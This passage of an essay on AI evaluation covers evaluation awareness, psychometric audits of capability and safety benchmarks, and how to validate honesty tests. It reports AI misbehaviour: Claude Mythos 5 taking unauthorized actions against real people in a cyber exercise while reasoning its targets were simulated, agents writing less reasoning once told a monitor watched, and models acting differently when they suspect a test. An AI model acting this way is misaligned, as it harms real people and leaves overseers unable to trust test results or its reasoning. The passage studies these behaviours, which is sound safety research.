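A model may consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and even a model that believes it may not behave any differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. If a model were fully invariant, its scores would still be informative even if it recognized every test.

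cheema describes a narrower measure used by Anthropic, in which investigators examine a model's internal activity for signs that it treats the situation as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic reported how often this happened but gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because the direction determines whether the tests made the model look better or worse than it is.

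A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would elsewhere. It may behave better because it expects a grade, or worse because it thinks it is in a simulation where nobody real will suffer. This became a practical concern in July 2026, when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with live internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations.

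Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its apparent belief that the exercise was unreal is therefore a weak excuse. The researchers recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because the model can make the same mistake outside a test.

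Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test episodes. If it would act the same way in real use, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in no more than about 0.3 per cent of similar cases. Now suppose that it took 960 of those episodes for tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 40 show how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, and the same calculation gives

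1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.07

The testers could then rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 7 per cent, more than twenty times as high. This estimate is pessimistic because it treats every episode in which the model considered the possibility as one in which it adjusted its behaviour. It could also be too optimistic, because the 40 episodes may have been the simplest ones, with little opportunity to misbehave. More tests of the same kind would help very little.

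Reading the model's reasoning only partly solves the problem. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after researchers told them that a monitor was watching. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could do this only for problems that would take at most six. A model that can do this much unwritten work could also recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

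Awareness of being tested also makes it hard to tell whether models are improving. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the difference. Comparing episodes in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't won't settle this, because they also differ in other ways. Researchers would have to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same, then see whether its behavior changes.

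## Psychometric audits of AI capability and safety benchmarks

A benchmark might measure the wrong thing even if AI models never recognized it as a test. Researchers have begun to look for this problem with tools psychologists developed for testing people. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, and study which scores rise and fall together.

### A general factor in capability scores

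AI models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked models on benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, and correlations were almost as high between benchmarks of different skills as between benchmarks of the same skill.

Early factor analyses produced different explanations for such correlations. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found a single general factor. The blog attributes the difference partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a set of tests broad enough to cover human abilities, and nobody had done the same for AI.

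Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a later analysis of many more benchmarks. One weighted sum of the scores, with every weight positive, accounted for about half the variance, which is within the usual range for *g* in people. A second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Many models had scores for only some of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may have made the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

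The models also come from different years, and newer ones beat older ones at nearly everything, so their scores rise together over time like the quantities in Gould's turtle example. If release date accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in each of two benchmarks, and they had nothing else in common, they would correlate at √0.73 × √0.73 = 0.73. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more highly for this reason. Psychologists avoid the problem by comparing children of the same age, and benchmark studies could similarly compare models released within the same few months.

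Epoch AI also asks whether the general dimension is "deep" or "contingent". A deep dimension would be a single ability that governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it would improve everything. A contingent one would reflect separate abilities that developers all work on because customers want models that can do everything. Both would produce much the same scores. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. A better test would be an unusual task that no developer had trained for, but outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on.

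### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Whatever its cause, the general dimension lets Epoch AI summarise each model's capabilities in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No single benchmark can compare models over several years, because each is too hard for much older models or too easy for much newer ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) described a solution similar to linking different versions of a test. It uses models tested on several benchmarks to connect those benchmarks, which puts all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

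The index uses the two-parameter IRT curve, with a whole benchmark in place of an item and the model's score on it in place of a pass or fail. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the scale, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
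| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty more sharply, but WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

Epoch AI compares the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to an IQ test, but renorming an IQ test hides any general rise in scores. The ECI keeps such a rise visible by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. The record is 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

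Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if the model doesn't. Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October its score was 169, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. In Lee's breakdown by subject, Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 despite a lower general score of 164. The general index would have misled someone choosing a model to write software.

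The size of a gain is harder to interpret than the ranking. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But an IRT model fits just as well if an analyst stretches one end of the scale, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims about the speed of AI progress need a linear scale that nobody has. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year means exponential growth in task length, by a factor of about seven each year (2^(14/5)).

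Epoch AI has also compared the index with an outside criterion, how well models do its own staff's work. In October it gave six models eleven realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both near the top of the index, did best, but neither reliably met the organisation's standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and the two that topped the index also fell short. The index seems to predict fairly well which model will do better at such work, but not whether it will do the work well enough.

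When a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, Epoch AI uses only the highest in its index. This is sensible for measuring maximum performance, but it would be dangerous to copy in an alignment index, which would then score each model only on its best behavior.

### Safety scores that follow capability

If capability affects nearly every score, it may affect safety scores too. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a measure of general capability does (reported in Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*). A developer could then train a larger model, see its safety scores rise, and announce progress on safety without having done anything to improve safety.

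Correlation with general capability also weakens the usual evidence for validity. Two honesty benchmarks may agree closely only because scores on both rise with general capability, so a researcher would have to remove the effect of capability before treating their agreement as a sign that they measure honesty.

Some overlap between capability and safety benchmarks is legitimate, because a more capable model may do less harm by accident. But a rise in a safety score for this reason is not evidence about the model's dispositions.

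### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai and colleagues went further, asking whether benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing agree with one another. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. Developers' descriptions of what a benchmark measures are often vague, so the researchers sorted the benchmarks under eleven labels of their own, such as reasoning, bias and refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best models barely outscored mid-ranked ones and four because the answer format distorted the rankings.

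By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, benchmarks with the same label should rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks with different labels do. The capability benchmarks met the first condition but mostly failed the second, because a reasoning benchmark agreed with a knowledge benchmark about as well as with another reasoning benchmark. Many safety benchmarks failed the first condition. Within refusal, bias and safety detection (recognizing unsafe content), correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others that shared their label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

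The researchers also analyzed responses to individual items. They fitted a one-parameter IRT model to pairs of benchmarks, with either one shared trait or a separate trait for each benchmark, and tested both versions on held-out responses. They measured accuracy as the chance that the IRT model assigns a higher probability of passing to a randomly chosen pass than to a randomly chosen failure.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in accuracy from separate traits |
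|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal | 0.062 |

A gain near zero means one trait explains both benchmarks about as well as two. The gains are all small, partly because item difficulty alone predicts many responses. Even so, separate traits helped more for safety benchmarks with the same label than for capability benchmarks with different labels.

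Refusal and over-refusal are the clear exception to the poor separation between labels. Developers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that turn down harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process. Models that do well on refusal tend to do badly on over-refusal, as expected if the benchmarks measure what their names suggest. This doesn't prove that there are two traits, because a single trait, caution, would raise one score and lower the other. The shared-trait model can't represent this inverse relation unless the researchers first reverse one set of scores, and part of the 0.062 may come from that limitation. The refusal benchmarks also agreed poorly with one another.

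### The influence of scoring format

Desai and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much the similarity between benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal depended on sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match or an AI judge) and on sharing a concept. Format mattered more, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for concept. When they classified formats only as AI-judged or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the benefit of a shared concept disappeared.

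An AI judge may be creating a halo effect, like the classmates whose ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated highly. If it favours a polite, cautious style, models with that style will do well on anything it marks. But some of the format effect may be real, because choosing "refuse" from a list is a different act from refusing.

Bias benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Scores agreed more closely across sections of one benchmark, such as the gender and race sections of BBQ, than across different benchmarks about the same group. If gender bias were a single attribute, scores on BBQ's gender section should agree best with scores on other tests of gender bias.

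BBQ's accuracy score also correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23), because poor reasoning can lower the score as well as bias. For example, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to know. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it is bad at reasoning. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score developers publish with a commercial model.

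A second benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, was more closely related to knowledge than to bias. It has models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their race, gender, age and education, and penalises differences between groups. A model that knows more about actual inequality may therefore get a worse score. The evidence is weaker than for BBQ because the researchers' suspicion about DecodingTrust-Fair came from the same correlations they then used to test it. The link between BBQ and reasoning came from an earlier factor analysis, so the new data could have contradicted it.

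Desai and colleagues do not call the safety benchmarks badly made. Two benchmarks labelled "bias" may disagree because one is poor, or because they measure different things that people call bias, and the correlations can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers also did not remove the effect of general ability from the scores. Because many models are related, they resampled whole families of models when estimating uncertainty. They found similar patterns in models released before and after October 2024.

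### One safety benchmark, item by item

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* and examined one benchmark closely. They asked whether there is a single attribute, which they called harmful refusal, that makes a model turn down dangerous requests. Following Borsboom and colleagues, they reasoned that a test can't measure an attribute that doesn't exist.

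Stewart and colleagues started with HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University. Four of its five datasets might measure refusal of harmful requests, but models passed 92 to 94 per cent of the items on three of them, which left too little variation to analyse. They therefore used only the fourth, HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 67 per cent, and analysed the responses of 81 models to 398 of its items. Of these items, 199 were direct harmful requests, 99 put a harmful request in a longer scenario, and 100 asked for copyrighted text. Two AI judges had scored each response, which counted as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

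The researchers fitted IRT models with different numbers of dimensions to 80 per cent of the responses and used them to predict the rest. They measured the errors by log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the IRT model gave to the observed response. A lower log-loss is better, and e^(−log-loss) gives a typical value of *p*.

| IRT model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual response |
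|---|---|---|
| Predict 67% for every item | 0.63 | 53% |
| Best one-dimensional model | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The first row is a simple calculation from the pass rate, added for comparison. The three-dimensional model beat the best one-dimensional model in all five random splits of the data, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Stewart and colleagues preferred three dimensions to seven because the extra four hardly improved the predictions. But a single dimension, together with item difficulty, achieved most of the improvement over guessing.

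The copyright items account for much of the rest. Refusing direct requests and refusing requests within a scenario correlated at 0.785, but copyright correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively. Reproducing a song lyric probably depends largely on having memorized it in training, so a model that didn't memorize it will pass without refusing. When the researchers removed the copyright items, adding a second dimension lowered log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which means the typical probability given to the observed result rose from 75 to 76 per cent. They still count this as evidence against a single dimension, though not as proof of two distinct attributes. For many practical purposes, a score without the copyright items might be close enough to a measure of one attribute.

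Stewart and colleagues also tested for differential item functioning between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. After matching models on their overall refusal score, they found 13 items that one company's models passed significantly more often. When they matched models separately on each type of request, only one such item remained.

Mixing different abilities in one score can produce this result. Suppose one model passes 30 copyright items and 240 others, while a second passes 70 and 200. Both total 270, so the tester matches them, and the copyright items then look biased in favour of the second. Matching on copyright scores alone would remove the apparent bias. But Stewart and colleagues warn that these narrower scores come from the same items being tested for bias and could hide a real difference between the companies.

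The audit has other limits, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. Eighty-one models is a small sample for estimating the properties of 398 items, and models from the same company are not independent test-takers because they share training methods. The AI judges may also have made errors. One judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and if it was slightly lenient towards OpenAI's models on every item, the DIF analysis would not have detected the bias. HarmBench's original scoring method might also give different results.

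### How developers define and score their benchmarks

Two large reviews suggest that these problems are common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only about two in five benchmarks therefore had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Alignment benchmarks often lacked one because they measure qualities such as "harmlessness".

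In 61.2 per cent of the papers, the attribute being measured had several parts, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately. About half (53.4 per cent) offered some evidence of validity, though sometimes this was only the authors' suggestion that their design captured what users wanted. The choice of questions was also a problem in some benchmarks, which reuse problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition where the numbers are easy to work with because calculators are forbidden. A model could do well on these problems and still fail when the numbers are large.

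Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. If one model passes 84 of 100 items and another passes 80 of a different but equally difficult 100, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, so the 4-point lead could easily be luck.

The reviewers' judgements were not very reliable. When two of them coded the same paper, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but it is easy to tell whether a paper contains a statistical test.

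Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 81 per cent covered only known risks with fixed test cases, and 38 per cent based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Pass rates were the main or only result for 79 per cent. A pass rate can count a rude joke and instructions for making a nerve agent as one failure each, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm.

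In 68 per cent of the benchmarks, the model answers only one message. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may give in after the user rephrases it ten times, and an agent working for hours can do harm that isn't visible in any single message. Desai and colleagues also left out benchmarks with longer exchanges to save computing time, so their findings may not hold for tests of agents.

Yu and colleagues want developers to estimate how much harm a failure rate leads to in actual use. In a trial with simulated conversations about teenagers' suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5 per cent of the time. The estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These estimates depend on rough assumptions about who uses which system and how often. They could help a health authority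 decide where to act first, but they are weak evidence of which model is better aligned.

### Safety as a composite

A defender of safety benchmarks can reply that the parts of safety need not correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, in which doctors give a newborn baby 0 to 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and add them up. The total can be useful even if the five signs are only weakly related, because each sign matters in its own right and doctors don't claim that a single attribute causes them all.

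This is a good defence of a total score such as HELM Safety's. Refusing to help with a weapon and refusing to reproduce a novel may have nothing in common, but a company can care about both and want a summary. Stewart and colleagues accept that a total score can rank models on overall safety. They object to reading it as a measure of one attribute, or as proof that one model is safer than another in a particular respect.

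The defence doesn't address everything the audits found. If BBQ accuracy mostly reflects reasoning, adding it to a composite doesn't make it a measure of bias. If two refusal benchmarks rank models in different orders, whoever builds the composite still has to decide which one to include. And if benchmark scores depend on whether an AI judge marked the answers, the composite score will depend on that too.

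A composite also needs weights, and the case of refusal and over-refusal shows how much they matter.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Equal weights | Harmful requests count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50 | 75 |
| Refuses nothing | 0% | 100% | 50 | 25 |
| Refuses at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |

With equal weights, three models that behave completely differently get the same score. With unequal weights, the useless model that refuses everything ranks first. Statistics can't determine the right weights, just as they couldn't settle which definition of test fairness a college should adopt.

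Averaging also lets a strength in one area offset a dangerous weakness in another. A regulator can prevent this by setting a minimum for each area. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, recommend reporting capability, the robustness of a model's behaviour and the developer's openness separately instead of combining them into one safety score. Whoever approves or rejects a model must still combine the results, but separate scores make the trade-offs visible.

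Hospitals can also check the Apgar score against what happens to the babies, and so learn whether a low total signals danger. Developers can rarely check composite safety scores this way. Yu and colleagues found that these scores are typically based on the output of an automated labeller or the judgment of an AI model. Without records of harm in actual use, a developer can't tell whether a model that scores 80 is any safer than one that scores 70.

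## Which methods carry over from people to AI models

Not everyone thinks it is sound to borrow psychologists' methods for AI models, as the audits of safety benchmarks did.

### Two positions and their overlap

Wang, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) that psychometrics supplies the science that AI evaluation lacks. Developers can't test a general-purpose system on every task its users will think of, so Wang and colleagues propose measuring a few constructs, such as clinical reasoning and communication, to predict how well a system would do as a medical assistant, even in kinds of medical work that don't exist yet.

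*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a model a human personality test to attaching a heart monitor to a robot arm and getting what may look like a reading, even though the robot has no pulse.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wang and colleagues also warn against giving models tests written for people, noting that reversing the order of the questions hardly affects people but can greatly change a model's answers. Both groups want new tests built for AI, with evidence of reliability and validity. Sühr and colleagues even suggest the professional *Standards* for human testing as a blueprint, though they would also accept a framework built from scratch.

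They differ more over whether a few constructs explain what models do. Wang and colleagues assume so, and cite the factor analysis that found three factors in the scores of 29 models. Sühr and colleagues reply that tests of "machine intelligence" might correlate only because they all reflect how much computing power went into training. This is a serious objection. Even without it, the hope of predicting how models will perform in untested work looks too optimistic, because ability tests predict job performance only modestly even among people.

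### Borrowed and purpose-built questionnaires

Human personality tests do badly on models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. About half of its items are reversed, so an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Suppose each answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, depends on a trait level θ and a bias *b* towards one end of the scale:

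average on ordinary items = θ + *b*

average on reversed items = 6 − θ + *b*

If respondents differ mainly in θ, the two averages should correlate negatively, and if they differ mainly in *b*, the averages should correlate positively. Across the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. The researchers estimated that bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people.

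A model that answers 4 to everything gets a trait score of exactly 3, the middle of the scale, and looks like a well-balanced person. Most of the 56 models were fairly small, and the ten commercial ones were less biased, so the figures may overstate the problem for the best models.

Writing new questions for AI models doesn't make their self-reports match their behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing too much. The answers formed five factors with reliabilities of at least 0.93. But when 151 people rated samples of the same models' behaviour, the self-reports correlated with those ratings at only 0.09 on average. Raters judged models that described themselves as cautious to be no more cautious than the others (*r* = −0.14).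 Wordiness was a partial exception (*r* = 0.40).

The results support what Sühr and colleagues say about human tests, but also show that a purpose-built test can fail in the same way. Ordinary psychometric methods revealed both failures, through reversed items in one case and comparison with an independent measure in the other. These methods carry over to AI models much better than the tests do, though some of their assumptions don't hold for the models.

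### No population to supply norms

An IQ of 100 is meaningful because it is the average for a population of people, and AI models have no comparable population. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built from a few originals. If a model ranks exactly in the middle of 100 models and someone then uploads 400 slightly altered copies of a weaker one, the first model now beats 90 per cent of the group. Its deviation IQ rises from 100 to 119, although its behaviour has not changed.

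Testers can avoid norms by fixing the scale in advance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for 18 scales, which a language model used to rate how much of each ability a question demands. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic. A model's ability then depends on which levels it can handle, regardless of how other models perform. However, the scale still depends on the rubric writers' judgement.

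Dispositions need a further change, because more of one isn't always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, but a very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. They therefore replace the single rising curve of item response theory with a rising curve multiplied by a falling one:

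P = *A* / [(1 + e^(*a*(*l* − θ))) × (1 + e^(*a*(θ − *u*)))]

Here *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the acceptable range, *a* sets how sharp the limits are, and *A* scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle. At either limit the chance of success is about one half.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 28 dispositions, including the Big Five and ten human values. A language model wrote 8,376 multiple-choice items, each meant for a particular range of a disposition, and a second model rated them without seeing the intended range. The second model's range matched the intended one exactly for 30.5 per cent of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. This checks the labels but does not measure any model's disposition. Romero and colleagues say that some of the human distinctions they kept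 may not hold for AI.

### Test-takers that are related or have seen the test

Most statistical methods assume independent test-takers, but many models descend from the same original. Suppose 100 models fall into ten families of ten, and scores within a family correlate at 0.8. For estimating an average, they are worth only

100 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 12

unrelated models. Contreras checked for this by repeating the factor analysis without each developer in turn. Most of the factors survived, but the wordiness factor changed markedly when OpenAI's four models were left out, so it may partly describe one company's products.

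Testers also assume that the questions are new to everyone taking the test. Human pupils get coached, but a model can be trained on the test questions themselves. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and promised only verbally not to train on it. The paper gives no evidence that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders had no way to check. Developers can also train on problems that closely resemble a benchmark's without copying any, and writing new questions helps much less against this than against copying.

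### Roles and versions

A psychologist who tests a child twice knows it is the same child. Wang and colleagues ask whether a model told to play two different characters counts as one person or two, and whether a retrained model is still the same person. They suggest treating large variation in the scores as a sign of a population rather than an individual. For alignment, it is simpler to define the test-taker as a model together with its instructions. An agent told to keep the client happy may hide a mistake that it would report if told to be a careful auditor, so an average of its scores under the two instructions would not accurately describe its behavior under either one.

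Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science* that an agent's score partly reflects its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and handles its errors. If a company changes the scaffold, it is therefore testing a different system, even if the model is the same.

Psychologists could also study the same people for decades. Researchers followed Scottish children tested in 1947 for sixty-eight years, while a developer may replace a model before anyone has collected enough evidence about its behavior. A test that predicted well for four earlier versions deserves some trust with the fifth, but it could stop working with any new version.

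### Rare and severe acts

Psychometric scores mostly describe averages. This suits a school, because one bad answer hardly matters, but an agent that deletes a customer's records once in 10,000 tasks may be unacceptable however well it does the rest. If tasks are independent, the chance that a test of 1,000 tasks reveals nothing is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 = 0.90

The agent would pass nine times out of ten. The tester would need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the act at least once. Customers who gave the agent a million tasks would see it about 100 times.

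Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. They estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer, which can be far below 1 per cent, instead of recording whether it gave one. They then looked at how this probability rises among the riskiest requests. In their model, when the probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests goes up tenfold. In an invented example where the factor is two thirds, if the riskiest of 1,000 requests had a probability of 10⁻⁹, the riskiest of 10,000 would have a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 100,000 would have a probability of 10⁻⁴.

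| Riskiest request among | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^−6 | Measured |
| 100 | 10^−4 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 10,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.19, or 6.5% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous information to forecast the risk among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Such forecasts are useful, but they assume that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model treats both alike. A model that recognizes tests may treat them differently. The method would also be expensive for agents, since a tester would have to repeat jobs that take hours.

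### What testers can do only with models

A true score is defined by endless independent repetitions of a test. Nobody can test a person that way, but a tester can come close with a model by starting a new conversation each time. Contreras gave each item to every model 30 times. Samples of behaviour can also be much larger than with people. Hartshorne and May tested each child for about four hours, while Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each dangerous substance they studied.

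Researchers can also look inside a model, and some have found internal patterns linked to misbehaviour. These patterns still need validating as measures, since a pattern linked to lying might also appear when the model processes fiction about liars. Outsiders often lack this access. Even the probabilities of answers were available for only seven of Contreras's 25 models.

The most valuable advantage of testing AI models rather than people is that researchers can create the attribute they want to measure. On the causal account of Borsboom and colleagues, a test of honesty is valid only if differences in honesty cause differences in scores. Psychologists can't make a child 20 per cent less honest to see whether the score falls. AI researchers could copy one model several times and train each copy to hide failures in a different share of cases, such as 5, 20 or 50 per cent. A tester who didn't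 know which copy was which would score them, and the researchers would check whether the scores put the copies in the right order.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ran a weaker version of this experiment. They instructed models from six families to be, for instance, more or less averse to risk. Their estimates of the models' dispositions shifted accordingly and predicted behaviour on other tasks. But a model that acts recklessly when instructed to may only be following the instruction. Training the disposition into the model, so that it appears without instruction, would be a better test.

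Even that experiment would have limits. Training a model to hide failures may also make it terser or less able, and the scores may change for that reason instead. Researchers would need control copies trained to be terse but honest. A planted habit may also be cruder than one that arises by itself, and so easier to detect. Finally, even if a test passed, differences in honesty might explain only a little of the ordinary variation in its scores. Failing would be more informative than passing, because researchers shouldn't use a test that can't pick out a copy that hides half its failures to look for subtler dishonesty.

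### From a concept to a score, and from a score to a claim

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework from political science that separates four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition of what to look for. The instrument is the procedure for finding and counting it, and the measurements are the resulting scores.

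Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. A tester might define such text by certain patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, then write guidelines for people to count those patterns in a model's output. Keeping the definition separate from the instrument shows where a mistake lies. Someone with a disability might object that the definition leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", and can do so without knowing anything about the software. If the software leaves one of the counts out of the total, the mistake is in the instrument rather than the definition. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go from the background concept to the instrument without writing a definition, so nobody can tell what they meant to measure.

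*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts with the claim someone wants to make. A high score on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, might support the claim that a model can answer such questions, that it can answer graduate-level science questions in any format, or that it can reason in general. For the narrowest claim, a tester mainly has to show that the questions cover the subject and that the result holds in other settings. Reasoning is a construct, so a claim about it needs the full range of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl asked for.

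The second framework is therefore easier to satisfy, because a flawed test can still support a modest claim. The two work best together, since a tester who uses only the first may define a concept carefully but then claim too much for the scores. Using the second alone may mean interpreting scores from a poorly defined test.

### A worked example: honest reports of failed work

Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI agent admits when it has failed at a task. The background concept is honesty, which is too broad to measure directly. A workable definition might be that *when the agent's own record shows that a required part of the task failed, its final report tells the user so in terms the user can understand*. This excludes failures the agent had no evidence of, because failing to report those is a matter of ability. Under this definition, an agent that conceals known failures from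 the user isn't honest, even if the company told it to conceal them.

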